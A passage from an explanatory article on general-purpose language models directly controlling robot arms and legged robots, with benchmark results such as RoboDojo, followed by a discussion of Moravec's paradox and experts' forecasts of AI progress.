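These results don't contradict GEN-1's 99%. Generalist chose its jobs, collected data for each one and tuned the system until it worked, while the Pennsylvania researchers gave a model whatever tasks they liked. The outside tests also used older models, and the simulated tests may be harder or easier than the real tasks. Together, the results suggest that a company can now make a general model reliable at a chosen repetitive job, but that a robot can't yet be trusted with an arbitrary chore in a home. The two hours of laundry folding with π*0.6 are encouraging,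 but a robot left alone in a family's home would have to work for weeks and deal with whatever is on the floor.

Outsiders may soon be able to test newer models. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models through an online service, still in beta, that lets customers train and run them on their own robots. GEN-1 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 are available only to selected partners.

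## Can a general-purpose language model control a robot?

Vision-language-action models are language models trained further on recordings of robots. In 2026, researchers began to skip that training and connect robots directly to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outscored all 40 trained robot policies on the leaderboard of a broad robotics benchmark, though it failed more than three quarters of the time.

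### How the control loop works

Language models have helped to run robots for several years, but mostly as planners. The model would choose a step such as picking up a sponge, and a trained policy or a hand-written routine would carry it out. With a *language model as policy*, the model chooses the motions itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested this on a simulated robot with two six-jointed arms. Each turn goes as follows:

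1. The model receives the instruction, pictures from three cameras (one on the robot's head and one on each wrist), the joint angles, and the position, orientation and opening of each gripper.
2. It replies with a target for one or both grippers, using up to seven numbers for each: three for position, three for orientation and one for the opening. It adds a short note giving its reasons.
3. Ordinary software, with no learned parts, works out the joint angles and moves the arm. If the arm can't reach the target, it stays still and the model receives an error message.
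4. The model receives new pictures and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from the target.

The loop repeats until the task succeeds, the model gives up, or it reaches the limit of 100 turns. The model gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the pictures.

This is closed-loop control, and the model can correct large errors. In one test, Zhang and colleagues reversed the coordinate axes without explaining the change. Astra sent the gripper the wrong way, then wrote that the wrist camera now showed the near edge of the table and that it must have confused forward and back. It picked up the scissors on its 19th turn. Astra had solved all eight test scenes with normal axes, and it solved four of them with the axes reversed. The limits listed in its instructions were also reversed, which may have given it a hint.

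### Near zero in July 2026

Two months before Astra came out, the same kind of control hardly worked. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models from five companies control of a simulated arm for 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the highest. Newer models were better at reaching and touching the right object, but they still rarely grasped it.

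Giving the models accurate positions helped much more than giving them extra pictures. Overlays showing depth or the outlines of objects made little difference. But when the models could place a cursor on the gripper camera's picture and read off the object and distance at that point, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

### First place on RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 50 attempts at each. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best trained policy. The software that moves the arms can't alone explain Astra's score, because OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials with the same software, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9% in a shorter test.

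RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five categories and gives each the same weight.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra leads only because of the first category, where the trained policies almost always fail. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%.

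The contrast is even sharper for individual tasks. Astra succeeded at least 20% of the time on seven tasks where no trained policy reached 5%, but stayed below 5% on eight others where the best trained policy reached at least 20%.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
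| Stack blocks as instructed | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Play noughts and crosses | 0% | 58.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra did best on tasks where the robot had to work out what the instruction meant, and worst on tasks that required precise movement. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. It never completed the noughts-and-crosses task, although choosing the moves should be trivial for it. Pushing the T-shaped block is a partial exception, because it is a physical skill and Astra still did well, probably because it could look again after every push. Trained policies can learn this skill too, as diffusion policy did when trained on that task alone.

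Astra also had trouble with moving targets and two-handed work, as did the four strongest trained policies. It scored 4 out of 100 at picking a pictured object off a conveyor belt, and those four policies scored 0, though Astra scored 62 on another conveyor task. It also scored 4 at sweeping blocks, where one of its failures came from passing an object between hands, and none of the four policies did better.

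The comparison was not quite equal. The language models received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark awards partial credit, but the trained policies did not. However, some of those policies, including the released version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, had trained on RoboDojo's tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the policies' scores from the public leaderboard instead of testing the policies again.

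### What it means to lead with 22%

Neither Astra nor DM0.5 succeeded often enough to do a useful job. A score of 22.5% was enough for first place as much because trained policies cope poorly with a wide range of tasks as because of what a language model can do. A company that collects data for one job can do far better, as Generalist did when it reached 99% at folding boxes.

The result seems to be real, and few results in robot learning have this much independent support. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 26.9% for Astra on RoboDojo, using control software the team wrote itself. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, by a team at Apple (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), reports 26.4% with another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

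"Without robot-specific training" means only that nobody trained Astra further for these tests. OpenAI has not published everything Astra learned from, and Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that its training data included material related to the benchmark.

More importantly, a robot can get much of what it needs to know about a task from ordinary text and pictures. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) measured this knowledge separately from the ability to move. They began with Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available language model that is small by current standards. In 95% of simulated scenes, its plan named the right objects, destination and order. But only 36% of its motion commands were correct, and it completed 8.3% of the tasks.

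They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 40 simple simulated tasks, such as stacking objects and turning them over. After training, 85% of its motion commands were correct and it completed 74% of the test tasks, none of which it had practised. Astra completed 72% with the same software. On real arms, each succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, but the trained model took an average of 146 seconds per task and cost $0.29, while Astra took 397 seconds and cost $4.87. The small model is once again a policy trained for robots, but its robot training only had to teach it how to move. It learned this without any data from real robots, which is evidence against Goldberg's view that simulation is unreliable for handling objects, at least for picking them up and placing them.

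### Real arms: from one success in 33 to 104 in 108

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on physical robots, but stopped because it kept commanding unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They kept 33 trials from 12 tasks, and Astra fully succeeded in one, stacking bowls. These trials were selected from an unfinished test, so they are poor evidence of Astra's average success rate, but they show that it was not safe to use in this way.

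Other teams had better results. Zhou and colleagues report 40% success on real arms. Astra was reliable at simple picking and placing but failed completely at some tasks that restricted how the gripper could move. It succeeded 11.1% of the time on a simulated benchmark that Zhou's team built around such restrictions.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, gave Astra more freedom. It could write and run small programs to compute movements, as well as command the arms directly. The tasks included assembling parts after watching a video of a person, flipping dice, throwing at a target and folding a towel with two arms. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these tests Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of the tasks, but runs took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

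Bagherieh and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 controlled a real arm successfully in 104 of 108 trials across 12 tasks, such as nesting cups and sorting tools. Their software let the model write programs and gave it depth measurements. Two trained policies, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30 trials respectively. The comparison slightly favoured the language model because it could clear the error and continue after a collision stopped the arm, whereas a stop ended the trial for the other two. Without this advantage, it still succeeded in 94.

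Some of the robot's solutions were inventive. When it was asked to put a bowl on a plate, the bowl was upside down on a bin and too wide to grip. The robot slid the plate up against the bin, then pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. It also carried out a winning plan in a game of chess, moving the pieces itself and putting them away in drawers, whereas Hoane and Huang had to make the moves on the board for Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The chess game was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the robot could repeat the result.

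A successful trial lasted 280 seconds on average, and the arm waited for 211 of them while the model computed what to do. FLUX averaged 44 seconds on the trials it completed.

These results differ so much partly because the tasks and the control software differ. Pikus and colleagues ran Astra on the same ten real tasks with two sets of control software. With their own, which finds objects in the pictures and supplies their measured positions, Astra succeeded 96.7% of the time. With software from a group called Robocurve, it succeeded 36.7% of the time. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacked good measurements, as with Anthropic's cursor.

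### The Robocurve trend

Leet and colleagues, mostly from Robocurve, compared nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one real two-armed robot. Each model attempted each of six RoboDojo tasks 20 times, and some did so at several settings. The scores include partial credit. In the safe task, a model gets 25% for each of the three objects it puts inside and 25% for closing the lid. The best models averaged 45–48%, but on most tasks they rarely finished.

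The better models differed from the weaker ones in how they checked their grip when stacking bowls. The bowls were too wide to grip except by their thin walls, and the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a wall or nothing, so a model could only tell by lifting. The five stronger models did this consistently and completed the task in at least 70% of trials. The four weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding and completed it in at most 25%.

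The models improved quickly between July and October 2026. Leet and colleagues took each model that set a new record and fitted a curve of the form

score = *a* · 2^(*t*/*D*),

where *t* is the release date in days and *D* is the time the score takes to double. They found *D* = 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5.

That interval covers only random variation between trials, not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape, and four months is too short a period to tell whether it does. The models fall into a weaker group and a stronger one, so a single jump might fit the results about as well as steady growth. The trend also can't last long on this benchmark, because at the fitted rate a score of 48% would double in about eight weeks and couldn't double again.

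Each trial also ended after 40 actions. The models usually kept making progress until they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen cap so that it shot out of reach. Leet and colleagues expect that allowing more actions would almost certainly raise completion rates, so the scores measure efficiency as well as ability. An exception was standing bottles upright, which required the arms to stretch almost to their limit. The models stood up one bottle in six of 180 trials and never stood up two.

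Finally, Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own. Its grades don't seem biased towards its own trials, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out ahead of it. But it could have misread some of the footage, and a mistake that affected every model would not show up in the ranking.

No model was best at everything. The fastest version of Astra completed a step, such as putting one object in the safe, every 1.1 minutes at a cost of $4.51. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 4.2 minutes and cost $0.38. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score but needed more than eight minutes per step, and sometimes held an arm outstretched for so long that the motors overheated.

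### Practising by taking notes

A language model can also improve at a task without any change to its network. Bagherieh and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a folder in which to keep notes and code between attempts, and let it practise each RoboDojo task up to 48 times. The only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded. Its success rate in new scenes rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the team repeated the whole practice process five times for each task and tested the most successful set of notes. Still, it is higher than the 68.9% scored by Q0-Preview, the leader of the public board on November 6, which was already three times Astra's score in September.

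In one task, taken from mahjong, the robot has to take a tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. The tile must be the right way up to score, but the instructions don't mention this. The model compared pictures from a failed attempt and a successful one, found that the symbol was upside down in the first, and wrote down which end to hold. After one more round of practice, its success rate in new scenes had risen from 10% to 100%. Astra had scored zero on this task and the best trained policy 90%. Some of Astra's failures may therefore come from rules that the instructions leave out but that a trained policy can learn from its demonstrations.

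### Pairing language models with trained policies

Since the two kinds of model fail at different tasks, researchers have tried to combine them. In Berman and colleagues' study, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and a language model could accept, change or replace it. This worked far better than having the language model control the robot directly, but on familiar tasks every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview changed or replaced MolmoAct's movements too often. The language model was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, where the strongest language models sometimes succeeded.

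The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, found that the benefit of having Astra supervise a trained robot policy depends on how well that policy suits the task. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 26% of attempts alone and 48% when it supervised a version of the policy π0.5 trained on those tasks. π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements. On ten simpler tasks from another benchmark, RoboLab, π0.5 had no training on the tasks and succeeded in 36% of attempts alone. Astra succeeded in 98% alone and 92% with π0.5's help.

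Asking the language model to approve every movement is also slow. *Next-Manip* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a smaller, cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, to choose what controls the robot next. Luna selects a trained policy for skilled movement, and Astra for reasoning and recovery from a mistake. Astra hands control back when it has finished.

| Method, on 12 RoboDojo tasks | Success |
|---|---|
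| Astra alone | 14.8% |
| Trained policy (Simate) alone | 38.6% |
| Astra alone, with a condensed demonstration | 43.3% |
| Both, choosing between them at random | 30.0% |
| Both, with Luna choosing | 59.6% |
| Both, with Astra choosing | 61.7% |

Luna chose almost as well as Astra and cut calls to Astra from 76 to 29 per attempt. The version that chose at random did worse than Astra with a demonstration, so adding a second controller helps only if the right one is chosen.

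About two thirds of the gain over Astra alone came from the demonstration, which Liu and colleagues reduce to a few key moments. But Zhang and colleagues had found that demonstrations lowered Astra's success rate, from 22.9% to 17.9% when given as pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when given as a written account. The two groups used different tasks and formats, and Liu and colleagues ran only five attempts per task in their comparison, so it isn't clear when demonstrations help.

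The combination also worked on a real arm. Across four tasks with 20 attempts each, π0.5 succeeded 28.75% of the time alone and 77.5% with Astra's help. Astra wasn't tested alone on that arm, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from combining them.

### Legs, and a simulated humanoid

A legged robot, unlike a robot arm, falls over if it has to wait for its next command. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The team therefore paused the simulator while the models worked, but even then no model got a humanoid up from the floor.

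The Galbot Team had Astra produce detailed body movements for a simulated walking robot to follow. One 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in all. None of its five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal.

Language models do better when they write a program in advance or steer a trained walking controller. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to connect to a robot dog's sensors and write programs to drive it and find a beach ball. It finished four of these jobs in under ten minutes. In August 2025, a team of Anthropic employees had needed 181 minutes with help from an older Claude, and another team had needed 361 minutes without Claude's help. Opus 4.7 also tried to make the dog nudge the ball back to the start, but the pushes were too poorly controlled. People could do this with a hand-held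 controller because they kept watching the ball and adjusting.

Steering also exposed weaknesses in the models' vision. In Berman and colleagues' office, one model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot dog charging at the door. Another misjudged a bin as safely off to one side, and the robot walked into it and dragged it along. No model completed a full lap of the corridors.

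A trained controller can also keep a humanoid balanced while the language model decides what the robot should do. The Galbot Team reports that Astra, using such controllers, outscored earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks in HumanoidBench, a simulated test. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced another simulated test, in which language models control a Unitree G1 on ten household and industrial tasks after some practice.

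### Any robot with an internet connection

In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that this approach could spread much faster than earlier ones, even though dedicated systems still perform better. Engineers currently must fit a policy to each type of robot. A language model runs in a data centre and can control any robot that shares its sensor readings and accepts commands. An update to the model could therefore improve many kinds of robot at once, without new hardware. Isola expects researchers to overcome the delays and unreliability, but warns that hackers could exploit the connection between the model and the robots.

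The robots would also need protection from the model's mistakes. Leet and colleagues' software limits how far an arm can move in one action and keeps it within its operating range. Zhang and colleagues, whose equipment Astra damaged, call for independent safety checks and ways to stop the robot that don't depend on the model.

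## Which explanation of the lag fits the evidence?

Machines mastered chess and Go long before they could handle cups and doorknobs. There are four main explanations: evolution made seeing and moving very hard to copy, nobody recorded the data needed to learn these skills, robots had no easy way to practise, and robotics lacked money and good hardware. Each explanation implies an order in which machines should acquire skills.

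Machines reached a high level first at chess, then at naming objects in photographs, playing Go and walking over rough ground, and most recently at table tennis and research mathematics. They still often fail at household chores.

### Is there a pattern to explain?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for computers. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he objects that nobody has ever tested this, and that the result would depend on which tasks the test included. He gives examples of tasks that are easy for both, hard for both, hard only for people, and hard only for computers.

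| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Noughts and crosses; judging how bright a picture is | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Narayanan argues that AI researchers mostly ignore two of these boxes. Programmers routinely solve tasks that are easy for both people and computers without remarking on it, and almost nobody makes progress on tasks that are hard for both. Suppose 100 tasks fall evenly into the four boxes, so that difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for computers. If researchers discuss only five of the 25 tasks in each ignored box but all the tasks in the other two, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is −0.67 among the tasks they discuss.

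This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox, which says that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers. But Moravec's 1988 sentence only compared intelligence tests and checkers with a one-year-old's perception and mobility, so noughts and crosses has no bearing on it. Researchers also didn't always choose physical tasks for their difficulty. Papert gave vision to students as a summer project because he expected it to be manageable.

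Moravec did later make a more general claim. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Narayanan's demand for a test applies to this picture, and social interaction already looks out of place on the peaks. It involves more than conversation, but chatbots have come much further with it than robots have with hand-eye coordination.

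### Moravec: old skills need more computing

Moravec held that the sensing and moving parts of the brain contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Evolution has had little time to improve abstract thought, so people are bad at it, which is why it feels difficult. A computer should therefore need far more power to match people at seeing than at reasoning. In *ripples and puddles*, he added that eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, and that a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret a small part of that data.

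He estimated the power required from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program used about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. As a check, Moravec calculated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of this figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, though he had no independent evidence for that fraction.

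Robots lagged behind chess computers in 1997 partly because they had much less computing power. By Moravec's figures, a typical robotics program had about 250 MIPS that year, and Deep Blue had about 12,000 times as much. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers' programs ran at about 1 MIPS, because as prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper computers for more people instead of faster ones. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

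Later events support the part of the argument about computing power. In his retrospective, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec wrote that robots began to drive long distances in the mid-1990s, once they had around 100 MIPS. The two video-game chips used to train AlexNet in 2012 could together do about 3 trillion calculations a second, roughly the speed Moravec gave for Deep Blue. Object recognition improved sharply when vision researchers got about as much computing power as chess researchers had 15 years earlier.

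More computing power has not been enough, however. Moravec estimated the brain's power at 100 million MIPS and predicted that home computers would reach that before 2030. The best video-game cards have come close since 2022. Physical Intelligence's π0 ran on such a card and still failed at many chores. Moravec's estimate could be too low, but a robot would also need the right software.

The evolutionary part fits the evidence less well, because it predicts the wrong order for robots' progress on physical skills. Eyes that form images are more than 500 million years old, and walking on land is more than 350 million. Primates' grasping hands are about 60 million years old, and stone tools only about three million. If older skills were harder to copy, robots should have learned to use tools first, then to walk, then to see, but they improved in roughly the opposite order.

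### Erdil: old skills under strong selection

In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) points out that basic communication is another exception. It is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He suggests that a skill is hard to copy only if it is old and natural selection has strongly favoured doing it better.

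He argues that the genome is too small to store finished skills. It holds less than a gigabyte of information, while recording the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100,000 gigabytes. Evolution can therefore only have shaped the brain's structure and the way it learns.

Erdil estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Over the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns 30, this comes to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computing in training, and far more data. He reasons that if these systems did worse at a task, the brain must have a better method of learning it. Such methods should be most common for the skills that natural selection favoured most.

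This also offers a way to identify those skills. Strong selection for a skill leaves people with similar ability, so nearly everyone can pick up a cup, while one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task hard when the best performers far outdo the average. Erdil concludes that the skills that vary most between people should be among the first that AI takes over, as long as the people compared have had equal training.

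In December 2024, he predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, along with software engineering, before plumbing, car repair or surgery. His prediction has held for mathematics so far. This counts against Narayanan's view that the paradox has no predictive power, but it doesn't show that evolution is the reason for the lag, because the explanations based on data and practice predict the same thing.

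Erdil's version also doesn't easily explain the order in which machines learned physical skills. Seeing and walking evolved long ago and have always mattered for survival, yet machines learned both before tool use. He could reply that selection on human hands was even stronger, but he would need a way to measure it that doesn't rely on how badly robots use tools.

### Missing recordings

Physical Intelligence argues that robots lag because people record only what they can put into words. People don't post instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because they know how to do it but can't explain it. Even an expert violinist's instructions are only a starting point for a student, who still has to practise. The company therefore treats Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data, and Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is an estimate of that shortage. If this is right, machines should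 master a skill once somebody records enough examples of it, however long ago the skill evolved.

This explanation fits vision well, since the breakthrough came three years after ImageNet supplied labelled photographs. It also fits touch, where recordings are scarce and progress has been slow. And it accounts for the uneven results of language models that control robots. GPT-6 Astra and the small model that Pikus and colleagues tested were both much better at working out what to do than at moving precisely, as one would expect of models trained on text.

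Other machines, such as AlphaGo Zero and the four-legged ANYmal, learned without recordings of anyone doing the task. Pikus and colleagues' model later learned to move without such recordings too, by practising in simulation. A company could count such practice as data, but that would not explain why some skills are so much easier to practise than others.

### Cheap practice and a clear result

A program with an accurate simulator and a reliable way to score its attempts can produce its own examples. If this explains the lag, chess and Go should come first. Walking, drone racing and table tennis should follow, because engineers can simulate one robot body or one ball fairly well. Handling many kinds of object should come last, since each behaves differently and success is often hard to judge. Progress has roughly followed this order, with walking before handling, which the evolutionary argument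 does not predict.

Recognising photographs is an exception. The networks had no simulator to practise in and learned instead from photographs that people had labelled, so recorded examples can take the place of practice.

The video game Angry Birds is harder to explain, because it runs in software and keeps score, so it should have been easy for AI. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of beating the best players within three years, but people were still ahead when Scott Alexander reviewed the forecasts in 2023. The game could have served as a simulator, but the leading laboratories may never have seriously tried to train a program in it.

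Narayanan offers a similar explanation for the limits of AI reasoning. A chess program gets accurate feedback on millions of games, but no program can get accurate feedback on that many legal arguments. He also wrote that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved".

Results in mathematics soon tested that statement. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on roughly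 9%. In December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to GeekRadar (December 2026) in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

These were research problems with no known solution, so nobody could have given the models a list of the right methods. Narayanan's doubts about open-ended reasoning were therefore wrong for at least this part of science. His point about feedback holds up better, because mathematics is unusual in that software can check a finished argument. The Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45% of the October papers came with code for such a check. We can infer little from the results about law or medicine, where no similar check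 exists. People had also chosen the problems, and choosing problems is a large part of research.

### Hardware, money and attention

Hardware has sometimes held robots back. Physical Intelligence's gripper could not fit into a sleeve, and the Atlas robots of 2015 often had broken parts. But for tasks that robots learned from teleoperated demonstrations, the main obstacle was control, because a person first had to do each task remotely with the same robot's cameras and grippers. Hardware may still be the limit on tasks that nobody can teleoperate, and on how fast or how long a robot can work.

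Money and attention explain part of chess's early lead, as Moravec's figures show. If they explained the whole lag, machines should quickly master any physical skill that gets enough funding. Driving is the best test because it attracted large companies and budgets. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and its cars still can't be trusted with closed freeway lanes. Investment in robot learning has grown along with its recent progress, but it is hard to tell which caused the other because good results also attract investors.

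The table sets the remaining explanations against the order in which machines reached a high level.

| Skill | When | Old in evolution? | Many recorded examples? | Cheap practice with a clear result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Naming objects in photographs | About 2015 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Go | 2016 | No | Yes, but not needed | Yes |
| Walking on rough ground | 2020 | Yes | No | Yes, in simulation |
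| Table tennis | 2026 | Partly | Few | Yes, in simulation |
| Research mathematics | 2026 | No | Yes | Partly, through proof checking |
| Handling any household object | Not yet | Partly | Few until recently | No |

How long ago a skill evolved is a poor guide to when machines mastered it. Each skill that machines have mastered had either plenty of recorded examples or an easy way to practise, and handling household objects has had neither. The availability of data and practice therefore fits the order best. Computing power helps explain the timing, because learning from examples and learning by practice both need a lot of it. However, these seven skills are a small, hand-picked sample, and Narayanan's complaint about choosing tasks applies to them too.

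### What experts expected

Surveys offer a fairer sample, because the organisers listed the tasks before anyone knew the results. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol that March, so their question about Go added the condition that the program train on no more games than a top player has played. Taken together, the researchers gave each milestone an even chance of being reached by the date shown below.

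| Milestone | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Robots can fold for hours, but have not been shown to match shop staff |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, using only video of the screen | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but read unit data from the game |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | Late 2024 | Unlikely, given how rarely robots finish long, precise jobs |
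| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Spring 2028 | Probably met two years early |
| Beat the best Go players after the same number of games | Early 2034 | AlphaGo Zero used 4.9 million games, about 100 times too many |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | Late 2059 | Largely met, though people still set the problems |

The entry for the race is inferred from the Beijing half-marathon. At the winning robot's average speed, 5 km would take just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run it. The laundry forecast is harder to judge because AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a "feasible" task as something that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do within a year if it chose to. By that standard, laundry folding is arguably feasible already, but it would still be years later than forecast.

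The researchers expected machines to do all three physical tasks decades before publishable mathematics, but mathematics came before at least laundry and LEGO. Researchers repeated the mistake in a later survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave even odds of a robot wiring a new house within 17 years, AI proving publishable theorems within 22, and AI solving a problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list within 27. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, was produced with AI in November 2026. The forecasts were for AI working without human input, so how early the proof came relative to them depends on how much people contributed. Respondents most often named an occupation in computing or mathematics as among the last that AI could fully automate.

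So although AI researchers often repeat Moravec's paradox, their forecasts didn't follow it. Moravec and Erdil predicted the order of these particular tasks better than hundreds of specialists did.

The forecasts were shaky because they depended on how the question was asked. In 2016, AI Impacts asked one group when the Go milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the typical answer was in eight and a half years. It asked a second group how likely the milestone was within ten years, and the typical answer was 10%. Forecasts this inconsistent can't have come from a firm view of how AI would develop.

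Reviewers disagree about whether the experts got the order roughly right. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts with a Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. Shuffling their forecasts among the milestones raised the score to 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea of what would come first. But Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order in a 2022 repeat of the survey. Respondents to that survey predicted that AI would need until 2027 to win at poker, which it had already done in 2019.

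Levermore judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023. Progress had been faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The ten included none of the three physical milestones, but three of the 32 picked at random would all be unmet about 31% of the time (22/32 × 21/31 × 20/30). The survey alone therefore can't establish that physical tasks are harder for AI.

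The experts were most wrong about mathematics, where their predicted date was some 33 years too late. Their date for the race was about two years too late, and their date for laundry is already almost five years too early, unless the looser meaning of "feasible" applies. Forecasters also underestimated progress on mathematics tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Much of the recent gap between reasoning and handling objects comes from AI improving at mathematics far faster than expected, while forecasts for robots have been only a few years off.
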